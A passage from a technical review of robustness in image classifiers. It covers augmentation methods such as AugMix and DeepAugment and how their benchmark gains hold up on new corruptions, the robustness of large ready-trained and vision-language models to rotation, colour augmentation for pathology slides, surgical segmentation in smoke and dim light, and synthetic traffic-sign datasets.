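A correlation across augmentations doesn't prove that their resemblance to the test corruptions causes the gains. A better test is to remove that resemblance. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from the original fifteen by a related distance measure. The ImageNet version, ImageNet-C̄, includes plasma noise, checkerboards of missing squares, ripples of refracted light and bright sparkles. They set the severities so that a network with standard training makes about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they chose the corruptions before seeing how any of the augmentations performed on them.

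The last column of the table shows how much of each method's gain over standard training remains on the new set.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
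| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

(AutoAugment is a policy that a search algorithm tuned for accuracy on clean images, and Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs the textures of paintings.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian do equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian almost none. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from more data or a different architecture. Three of these had lower errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and the other two were within about a point, so the new set is not simply harder for robust networks in general.

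The remaining gains depend on a few corruptions. AugMix lowered the average error on the new set by 5.3 points, and nearly half of that came from blue-noise specks, where the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. These specks are scattered dark pixels, and Mintun and colleagues concede that they resemble impulse noise more than the distance measure suggests. On the other nine corruptions, AugMix lowered the error by an average of 3 points. On "inverse sparkles", where the standard network's error was 76.7%, no method lowered the error by more than 2.4 points.

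AugMix and DeepAugment both still lower the error on corruptions chosen to be unlike anything in ImageNet-C. Both draw on a wide variety of distortions, which makes it more likely that one of them will resemble a new corruption. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many dissimilar operations to an augmentation does little harm, as long as it includes one similar to the test corruption. But their results undermine the use of a single benchmark score as a measure of general robustness. Mintun and colleagues compare the list of augmentations to a training set and the list of corruptions to a test set. By that comparison, the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are a tiny test set, and researchers who tune their methods on it need a second one that they have not tuned on. Success on either set may still not carry over to natural photographs.

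### Fine and coarse detail

Augmentation sometimes reduces robustness, and the resemblance between training and test perturbations doesn't explain why. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how rapidly values alternate across an image. Pixel noise is mostly high-frequency, while fog and low contrast mostly affect slow changes over large areas. They found that training with Gaussian noise made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones.

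A simple filter shows how this can happen. Suppose noise adds +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 to a row of pixels. Averaging each pair of neighbours removes the noise completely, along with any equally fine real detail. Noise training favours filters of this sort, so the network relies more on coarse patterns. If fog then adds 0.1 to one half of the picture and nothing to the other, averaging neighbours leaves that change almost intact while removing fine detail that might have helped.

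Mintun and colleagues' individual results show the same pattern. Training with learned noise cut the error on blue-noise specks from 68.6% to 35.8%, but it raised the error on two kinds of noise that vary slowly across the image, from 71.7% to 75.5% on plasma noise and from 37.5% to 41.0% on brown noise. Some of that increase could come from the different training settings. The Patch Gaussian comparison doesn't have this difference in settings. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian lowered the error on blue-noise specks from 42.9% to 9.0% and raised the error on brown noise from 27.2% to 30.1%.

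Frequency does not fully explain the results either. Patch Gaussian's worst result on CIFAR-10 was for chromatic aberration, a lens fault that puts coloured fringes around edges. The error rose from 42.9% to 59.5%. Fringes are fairly fine detail, so noise training should have helped if only frequency mattered. AugMix lowered the same error to 19.2%.

The two explanations are also hard to separate when comparing the old and new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized-ImageNet did worse on their new set because it mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, and the new set has fewer of these. The same could be true of the noise methods. If so, they lost part of their gain because the mix of frequencies changed, not because the new corruptions were less similar to the training noise.

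### Newer augmentations

Yoo and Yoon attribute gains on new perturbations to how densely an augmentation covers the neighbourhood of each original image. On CIFAR-100, they found that AugMix produced many images close to the original, while RandAugment (a random choice of simple operations) and PixMix (which blends in other pictures) produced a few. StyleAug, which changes an image's style, and DeepAugment produced almost none, although DeepAugment produced many on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon report that augmentations with dense coverage improved robustness most consistently across corruptions, pixel attacks and changes of image style. The good ImageNet results for AugMix and DeepAugment fit this explanation, but they fit the one by Mintun and colleagues equally well, since both methods also produce a wide variety of distortions.

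A method that relies on changes of style is a harder case for the density account. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, add artificial images from a generative model to the training set and repaint some of the images in the style of paintings. To do so, their program converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps, and rescales each of the photograph's maps to have the painting's mean and standard deviation:

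$$c'=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s),$$

where $c$ is a map from the photograph and $s$ the matching map from the painting. A second network turns the result back into a picture. The shapes survive, but the textures now come from the painting, so the classifier can't rely on them.

The repainted images score poorly on the Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of image quality. It compares the statistics of artificial images with those of real ones, and lower is better. For CIFAR-100, the distance rose from 3.3 without repainting to 41.1 when the program repainted every artificial image. Yet accuracy and robustness both peaked when the program repainted 40% to 50% of the artificial images, at distances of about 10 to 13. For Tiny ImageNet, a network trained only on artificial images was most robust when all of them were repainted.

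Combined with a set of simple random operations, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.9% on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, which Siedel and colleagues describe as the best results so far on these small-image benchmarks. The AugMix network that Mintun and colleagues trained in 2021 reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10-C, but it had a different architecture and used no artificial images. The newer results suggest that images far from the original can be useful in training, at least in a mixture. They don't disprove the density account, because the training also includes unrepainted images and some that the method repaints only lightly.

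## Comparisons of large ready-trained models

Most of the experiments described so far used networks trained for the purpose, which keeps the networks fairly small. Other studies take dozens or hundreds of already trained classifiers, test them all on the same perturbed images and relate the scores to each model's size, training data and architecture. These comparisons can include models that no university group could afford to train.

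The drawback of comparing finished models, as with the two German traffic-sign networks, is that they differ in many ways at once. A classifier with more parameters has usually also been trained on more photographs, for longer and with stronger augmentation. Test settings also affect the results. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) ran finished models at eight input resolutions. For most models, choosing the best resolution clearly raised accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses, without changing the models.

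### Accuracy mistaken for robustness

A more accurate classifier usually does better on changed images too, so a gain in accuracy can look like a gain in robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured only the part of a score that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. From 78 models with standard training, they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on changed images from accuracy on ordinary ones. If a model $f$ has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1$ on ordinary images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on changed ones, its effective robustness is

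$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models that classify 80% of ordinary photographs correctly typically reach 68% on a changed set. A model that scores 80% on the ordinary photographs and 71% on the changed set then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 90% and 78% does better on the changed set, but its effective robustness is zero if standard models with 90% on ordinary photographs also typically reach 78%.

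The changed images included synthetic ones, such as 38 kinds of corruption and several pixel attacks, and natural ones, meaning unmodified photographs from another source. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to pixel attacks. Robustness to synthetic changes therefore rarely carried over to natural ones.

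ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in many small, hard-to-name ways, so this result doesn't rule out that training with synthetic rotations helps with a tilted camera. Comparisons can also mislead. In the same study, accuracy on artificially brightened or blurred images predicted accuracy on new collections of photographs better than most other synthetic tests did, yet models trained with brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those collections.

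Video frames better represent the transformations a moving camera produces. Taori and colleagues counted a frame as correctly classified only if the classifier was also right on the ten frames before and after it. Networks trained against pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. But this training lowered their general accuracy so much that the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

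The main exception was training on more data, although the gains were small and uneven. Effective robustness on new collections was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 categories and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. It was slightly negative for a network trained on Google's JFT collection of 300 million images. In a controlled test, Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet photographs per category by a factor of up to 32, and separately cut the number of categories to 125. Both cuts changed accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The number of photographs alone therefore doesn't seem to improve effective robustness, at least for sets smaller than ImageNet.

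### More photographs and more even accuracy across angles

Djolonga and colleagues first compared 39 ready-trained models, then trained their own so that they could vary data, training time and network size separately. They used a ResNet-50 and a network about twice as deep and three times as wide, and trained each for five different lengths of time on sets of 1.28 to 13 million photographs from ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet. They then trained all the networks briefly on standard ImageNet so that every network used the same categories.

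Training the larger network on the largest set for the longest time, rather than on the smallest set for the shortest time, removed 20% to 30% of its errors on most of the changed test sets. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network removed 5% to 20%. Longer training helped only if there was enough data. Unless the network had all 13 million photographs, the longest training gave lower accuracy than a run less than half as long. This is easy to miss when comparing finished models, because developers tend to combine large collections with long training.

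Djolonga and colleagues tested what the larger networks had gained by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto nature photographs and varying only the angle, position or size. In the rotation test, they turned the objects through a full circle in 20-degree steps. For each network, they divided the accuracy at each angle by the accuracy at its best angle. If a network did best on upright objects, with 80% accuracy, and got 40% on upside-down ones, its ratio for upside-down objects would be 0.5. As the training set grew, accuracy became more even across angles, positions and sizes, especially for the larger network.

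The networks became more tolerant of rotation even though the main training run used random crops and mirror images but no rotations. Rotation still doesn't count as unseen, because a dataset ten times larger also contains more objects lying on their side. The ratios also describe average-case rather than worst-case robustness.

### Four methods and six kinds of test

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the 2020 paper that introduced DeepAugment, compared larger models, attention modules, varied augmentation and pre-training on more data. Apart from ImageNet-C, their tests used

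- photographs with real blur;
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them;
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's categories;
- clothes at different sizes, viewpoints and degrees of zoom, some of them partly hidden;
- shopfronts photographed with other cameras, in other years and in other countries.

In the table, a plus means that the method helped and a minus that it made no marked improvement. Empty cells have no verdict.

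| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothes | Shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | + | + | + | + | − | |
| Attention modules | + | + | + | − | − | |
| Varied augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pre-training on more data | + | + | + | − | − | |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this summary highly simplified, but it shows how much conclusions about a method depend on the test. All four methods help with synthetic corruptions, but none helps with the clothing images.

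The results for blur are more encouraging than the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found. Models that did well on simulated blur generally also did well on real blur, though the gains were smaller. AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered a ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on simulated blur and from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur, so about a third of the gain carried over to real blur. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered the errors less, to 59% and 54.8%, but about two thirds of its gain carried over.

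### Transformers and convolutional networks

When vision transformers appeared, several comparisons found them more robust than convolutional networks, and some researchers credited their attention mechanism. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons had used models of different sizes and different training recipes. When they matched model sizes and trained the convolutional networks with the transformers' recipe, the convolutional networks withstood pixel attacks as well as the transformers did. The transformers were still more robust on images unlike the training set, even without extra training data, and further experiments suggested that most of this advantage came from their architecture.

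Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared transformers with newer convolutional networks, especially ConvNeXt, and found no clear winner. Both kinds shared weaknesses, such as relying on texture and background. ConvNeXt borrows many details from transformers but keeps convolutions. The advantage Bai and colleagues found for transformers may therefore have been over older convolutional designs such as the ResNet, rather than over convolution itself.

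Adding attention modules to a convolutional network gives mixed results. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, one such module lowered a ResNet-50's average corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 68.2, on a scale where the older AlexNet scores 100. A similar module lowered the error on renditions by less than a percentage point, and on a deeper ResNet that error rose from 58.7% to 60.0%. These modules only reweight the features of a convolutional network, so the results are weak evidence about full transformers.

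Another proposed explanation is that transformers rely more on shape and less on texture. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila tested whether reliance on shape makes a network robust. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on a hundred ImageNet categories with each of 39 augmentations. They measured reliance on shape using pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and tested every network on 17 altered sets of images. Networks that relied more on shape usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches, but worse on noise and blur, so reliance on shape doesn't explain robustness in general.

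Training with rotations raised average accuracy on the altered images from 38.9% to 41.7%, but it also raised accuracy on unchanged images from 89.1% to 93.8%. By the standard of Taori and colleagues, some or all of the gain on altered images may reflect the higher accuracy on unchanged images. Part of the gain may also come from adding transformed copies, which doubled the size of the training set.

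### Unseen, or merely somewhere on the web?

The largest improvement in the tables of Hendrycks and colleagues came from pre-training on a billion Instagram images, which lowered a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many photographs as ImageNet, lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. ImageNet's creators deliberately left out paintings, toys and other renditions like those in ImageNet-R, while Instagram has many. The Instagram network may therefore have done better because it learned something general about objects or because it was trained on thousands of drawings of each animal.

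In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, still do well on drawings and other renditions when trained without them. From LAION, a very large public collection of captioned images from the web, they selected one set that contained only natural photographs and another that contained only renditions, and trained CLIP models on them. They found that a significant part of CLIP's success on renditions depends on having renditions in the training data. They conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of robustness to unseen domains.

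This experiment controls the training data, so it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-trained models. However, it removes styles of picture, not transformations such as rotation or dim light. Removing every tilted object from a web-scale collection would be far harder, because tilt is a matter of degree.

The opposite approach is to keep the model and invent perturbations that the web is unlikely to contain. The web has plenty of blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer new to a model trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LAION-C*, a benchmark of six distortions designed to be unfamiliar to such models. It was difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini. Yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, whereas people had beaten the networks on most distortions in the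 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues. Familiarity with the test images therefore can't easily explain all of the robustness of large models. This conclusion assumes that the distortions are rare in the training data, which outsiders cannot check for closed models.

### Naming a rotation

Multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, answer questions about images in words. An encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model then processes these together with the question. Researchers can test whether such a model recognises a dog in a rotated photograph and whether it can tell how far the photograph is rotated. These abilities partly conflict, because an encoder whose output was perfectly invariant to rotation would give the language model no information about the angle. A model that can't tell the angle may therefore still be robust to rotation.

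In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models to identify the angle, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 50 photographs with subtle clues to their orientation.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
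| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The selection of pictures slightly favours people, because Niu and colleagues discarded those that at least two of their three human evaluators got wrong. But they discarded very few, and GPT-4o also reached only 19% at 270 degrees on a larger set of 300 mostly easier photographs. When it had to choose between clockwise and counter-clockwise, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" more than four times in five, whichever way the picture was turned. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a thousand other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. Its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept fluctuating, rising at one angle as it fell at the other.

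A vote helps considerably. The program

1. turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees;
2. asks the model for the orientation of each copy;
3. subtracts the added turn from each answer;
4. returns the most common result.

Suppose a picture is turned by 270 degrees, and the model mistakes 270 for 90 but gets the other orientations right. The copies are at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so the model answers 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the rotation added to each copy gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the vote is correct. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every orientation. Like the averaging over quarter-turns described earlier, the method relies on a small, known set of possible rotations.

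*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) found a similar gap in twelve models tested on pairs of views of an object. The strongest models almost always detected that the object had rotated, but even their rough estimates of the angle were close to guessing. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time. A simple linear classifier that read the models' internal numbers estimated the rotation better than the models' own answers. The encoder had therefore kept some information about the angle, but the language model made poor use of it.

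Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine open models a picture of a short string and asked what it would read when rotated 180 degrees. The strings used characters that become other characters when rotated, such as 6 and 9. Most of the models could read both the original and the rotated string when shown them, but the best model predicted the rotated string only 6.1% of the time. The models also did badly when given the string as text, so the failure isn't purely visual. Reading the rotated string doesn't test robustness either, because it looks like an ordinary upright string.

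### Recognising what a changed image shows

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the share of rotated pairs that the models correctly identified.

| | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Handwritten characters, 50 scripts | Printed English letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
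| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% | 31.6% |

A model can often match two photographs by what they show, without working out the rotation. Qiu and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether two images show the same object than when asked whether one is a rotated version of the other. They conclude that apparent robustness on photographs comes largely from familiar content. The drop from photographs to sketches supports this. The comparison with characters is weaker evidence, because those tests used rotations from 10 to 90 degrees instead of quarter-turns and half-turns. GPT-5.2 also did worse on printed English letters than on the mixture of familiar and rare scripts, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity helped.

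Rotation also affects what models can read from an image. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (August 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Rotation lowered the quality score, which was assigned by GPT-4o, by an average of 19.4 points, mainly because the models left things out, misread labels or described the structure wrongly. Low contrast lowered it by 4 to 7 points, and noise had almost no effect. Scientific figures contain a lot of text, so rotation may matter less when the task is to recognise an animal or a car.

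Small shifts can also change a model's answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about images and measured the share of images with at least one altered version that changed a model's answer. The share was 16% to 17% for shifts, about the same for padding or cropping, 23.9% for text written over the picture, and 37.6% for all the perturbations together. These shares grow with the number of altered versions tested.

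Rotating an image can change the correct answer to some open questions about it. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), which tests rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels, gives the example "Is the ball on the left blue?", whose answer could change if the picture is rotated. Rotation would not change the answer to whether there is an elephant in the room.

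*GeoBench* (2025) rotated the diagrams in geometry problems by up to 20 degrees either way, and the scores of Qwen models barely changed. But one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored no higher with the diagram than without it on five of the six kinds of problem. Its scores may therefore have been stable because it made little use of the diagrams, rather than because it is robust to rotation.

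## Evidence from medical imaging and driving

Software produced most of the image changes in the tests so far. Outside such tests, medical images vary with the laboratory that dyed the tissue and the machine that scanned it, and road signs look different with sun, rain and age. Testing on these images shows whether training on simulated changes prepares a classifier for real ones. The drawback is that real changes seldom occur one at a time. A hospital that dyes its tissue differently also has different patients, and often different experts labelling its images.

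### Tissue slides from other laboratories

Pathologists examine thin, almost transparent slices of tissue, so laboratories first stain the slices with dyes. In the most widely used method, haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin colours muscle and most other structures pink. A scanner then records the slide as a very large image. The shades depend on many steps of this process, so the same tissue can look purple in one laboratory's images and reddish in another's.

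Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, trained convolutional networks on slides from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center, and tested them on slides with a different appearance, nearly all from other centres. The data came from nine centres in all. The networks had to recognise dividing cells in breast tissue, cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, gland tissue in the prostate, and nine types of tissue in bowel cancer. Each input was a small square cut from a slide. The networks had the same design but trained with different augmentation, in which each level included the ones before it:

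1. quarter-turns and mirror images;
2. changes of size, elastic distortion, noise and blur;
3. changes of brightness and contrast;
4. changes of colour, made either by shifting hue and saturation or by varying the two dyes.

A program can vary each dye separately because the effects of dyes add up on a logarithmic scale. If a layer of dye lets through half the red light, a double layer lets through a quarter, which doubles the logarithm. The program takes the logarithm of each pixel's colour values, uses a fixed matrix to split them into the contributions of the two dyes, strengthens or weakens each contribution at random, and converts the result back into an image.

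The table shows the area under the curve (AUC). In a two-category task such as detecting tumours, this is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with a tumour than to a random image without one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The average excludes one of the nine test sets, dividing cells, on which nearly all the networks did well.

| Augmentation | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Bowel, Heidelberg | Average of eight sets |
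|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns and mirror images | 0.406 | 0.701 | 0.635 |
| Adding size, distortion, noise and blur | 0.214 | 0.720 | 0.579 |
| Adding brightness and contrast | 0.177 | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Adding slight changes of hue and saturation | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Adding slight changes of the dyes instead | 0.968 | 0.895 | 0.943 |
| Greyscale images, with brightness and contrast | 0.956 to 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.933 |

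(The greyscale entry for lymph nodes covers two hospitals. The Utrecht figure is 0.961, and 0.956 is for the Canisius-Wilhelmina hospital in Nijmegen.)

Without colour augmentation, the network reached only 0.177 on the Utrecht slides. This is much worse than guessing and means that it usually gave healthy tissue a higher tumour score than cancerous tissue. A greyscale network with the same augmentation reached 0.961 on the same slides, so the failure came from colour.

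These results strongly support the first claim. The first five rows differ only in augmentation, so the rise from 0.692 to over 0.92 must come from the colour changes. The test colours came from real dyes and scanners. The gain is far larger than in the hue experiments on ImageNet, probably because everyday photographs already vary in colour, while slides from one laboratory hardly do. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the network rely less on colour, since removing colour worked almost as well.

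The strength of the augmentation mattered little. Tellez and colleagues also tried a hue and saturation range ten times as wide and a dye range four times as wide, and performance again averaged about 0.94 with each. Colour augmentation lowered performance on Radboud's own slides by less than 1% on average.

Another remedy is normalisation, in which a program recolours every slide to match a template before classification. The best overall result came without normalisation, and none of the normalisation methods did well without colour augmentation. Normalising one large slide took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours.

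### What else differs between hospitals

The lymph-node data contained only ten slides per hospital, and the network trained on four of them. The slides were cut into more than a million squares, but these all came from the same patients and laboratories. Tellez and colleagues trained each network five times. The spread between those runs measures random variation in training, not how much results would vary across other hospitals.

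The hospitals' data differed in more than colour. The Heidelberg bowel images, for example, had six tissue categories instead of nine. Such differences can't explain the gain from augmentation, because the test images were the same for every network, but they make it hard to say why errors remain.

One test set comes closer to isolating the effect of equipment, because its prostate slides come from Radboud itself but were stained and scanned differently. AUC on these slides was 0.631 when training used only quarter-turns and mirror images, 0.936 when it included changes in brightness and contrast, and 0.957 with changes to the dyes. Brightness and contrast changes closed most of the gap on these slides but did not help on the Utrecht slides. Which augmentation helps depends on how the new images differ from the training images, and a hospital may not know that in advance.

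The researchers set the ranges by eye so that the augmented colours would include those of the test slides. By that standard, the test colours were seen transformations, though produced by other means. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a stain outside the ranges.

### Replaying an operation in smoke and dim light

Conditions are similarly hard to control in video from real operations. Smoke appears when a heated instrument touches tissue, so smoky frames also tend to show the instrument in particular positions. *SegSTRONG-C* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated smoke from instrument position by recording a surgical robot's movements over animal tissue and replaying them exactly, changing one condition each time. The changes were smoke from a fog machine, fake blood over parts of the scene, a dimmer camera light, and different background tissue.

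The task was segmentation, which means marking every pixel that belongs to an instrument. The main score is

$$\text{DSC}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts instrument pixels that the network marks, $FP$ background pixels that it marks by mistake, and $FN$ instrument pixels that it misses. If an instrument covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 of them plus 100 pixels of background, the score is 0.9.

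Ten teams entered the public challenge in 2024. They trained on clean footage but knew which conditions the test would contain. The organisers then ran a controlled comparison using two networks, UNet++ (convolutional) and Mask2Former (a transformer). "General augmentation" in the table is AutoAugment, a ready-made policy tuned on ImageNet. "Designed augmentation" adds artificial clouds for smoke, red ellipses and other patches for blood, and lower brightness and contrast for dim light. The last row for each network gives the results of training on real footage of the tested condition.

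| Network and training | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++, no augmentation | 0.915 | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| UNet++, general | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| UNet++, general and designed | 0.971 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.850 |
| UNet++, real footage | – | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.940 |
| Mask2Former, no augmentation | 0.868 | 0.556 | 0.736 | 0.345 |
| Mask2Former, general | 0.958 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
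| Mask2Former, general and designed | 0.958 | 0.840 | 0.948 | 0.806 |
| Mask2Former, real footage | – | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.865 |

Removing general augmentation lowered UNet++'s score by 0.06 on clean footage but by 0.19 in smoke and 0.26 in dim light. The augmentation policy was not designed for surgery, so this is some evidence for the second claim, though the policy's colour changes may resemble some effects of smoke and dim light.

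The rows for real footage show how much designed augmentation could have gained. For smoke, designed augmentation closed about three quarters of the gap between general augmentation and real footage for UNet++, and all of it for Mask2Former. For dim light, it closed about half the gap. For blood, it closed half the gap for Mask2Former and almost none for UNet++, which had little to gain. Both networks stayed below their clean scores even when trained on real dark footage, so some of the loss in dim light comes from missing information rather than unfamiliarity.

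These results probably overstate the benefit of designed augmentation slightly, because Ding and colleagues built it from the strategies that had worked best in the challenge. The test also contains only three recorded movements. The organisers acknowledge that, because everyone knew the conditions beforehand, the results provide little evidence about complications nobody had thought of.

Adding only real smoke footage to the surgical networks' training data also improved their scores with blood and in dim light, conditions missing from that training. By contrast, in the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, training on one group of transformations gave almost no benefit on other groups. The surgical networks may have learned to find instruments in any low-contrast picture, which would help in both smoke and darkness.

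The winning entry for smoke used a generative network trained on unpaired clear and smoky pictures from real keyhole surgery. This network turned the clean training frames into smoky ones, and a segmentation network trained with them scored 0.966, the same as UNet++ trained on real smoke footage. The team also had the best score in dim light, 0.910, although it used no augmentation designed for darkness. Training on smoke may have helped in dim light too, or the segmentation network's standard training settings may already have included changes of brightness.

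### Pre-training, size and design

UNet++ normally started from parameters already trained on other images. When it started from random parameters, its score fell from 0.931 to 0.813 with blood and from 0.782 to 0.614 in dim light, but only from 0.970 to 0.956 on clean footage. With smoke, the score barely changed. Pre-training helped most under some of the unfamiliar conditions, which a test on clean footage would not have revealed. Mask2Former failed to train without pre-training.

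Ding and colleagues tried UNet++ with ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and Mask2Former with four sizes of transformer, and found that larger networks brought negligible benefit. Djolonga and colleagues did find gains with larger networks, but those gains depended on having millions of photographs, and the surgical training set has only eleven short sequences.

Network design appeared to matter more. UNet++ and nnU-Net, both convolutional networks, scored 0.970 on clean footage, but on footage with blood UNet++ scored 0.931 and nnU-Net 0.752. The organisers attribute such differences mainly to architecture, though pre-training could explain part of this one, because nnU-Net usually starts from random parameters. No design was best in every condition. Among the six baseline networks, SegFormer, a transformer, had the highest score in dim light (0.797) but ranked only fifth on clean footage.

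Very large training sets did not solve the problem either. SAM 2 and SAM 3, general segmentation models that can mark almost any object, scored 0.891 and 0.900 on clean footage but only 0.463 and 0.576 in dim light, even with a few correct points supplied as a hint. Neither had trained on the challenge footage, so the comparison with the other networks is uneven, but the drop within each model is still large.

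To check the findings on real operations, the organisers trained a detector to draw boxes around instruments in CholecTrack20, a set of surgical videos. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.761 with general augmentation and 0.615 without it. On frames with both blood and smoke, the scores were 0.738 and 0.497. Designed augmentation raised the score by less than 0.03, presumably because the training videos already contained blood and smoke.

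### Worn signs, real and rendered

Researchers on traffic signs often build scenes in software because they can't repeat a real drive with only the weather changed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes synthetic images as a way to add rare or dangerous scenes that real recordings lack. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2024), Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues rendered 105,500 images of 211 kinds of German sign. They used a generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs to add dirt, scratches and faded colours. They lit the scenes using 327 recorded surroundings, and three quarters of the scenes included a tree that could cast a shadow on the sign.

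The researchers trained the same convolutional network, a small ConvNeXt, on three sets of images and tested it on all three. The real photographs come from the German benchmark that Berghoff and colleagues used in their 2021 test. CATERED is an older synthetic set made with a driving simulator.

| Training images | Real photographs | Synset | CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99.9% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
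| Synset | 98.3% | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 86.1% |

A network trained on photographs of traffic signs misread 0.1% of real signs but more than 10% of rendered ones. Training on rendered signs transferred well, with an error rate of 1.7% on real photographs. A plausible reason for this asymmetry is that Synset's rendered signs vary more in lighting and wear. But rendered images also have an artificial look that is absent from photographs. Rendering the same scenes with a simpler graphics program lowered the photograph-trained network's accuracy from 89.4% to 87.4%, so the choice of software alone makes at least a small difference.

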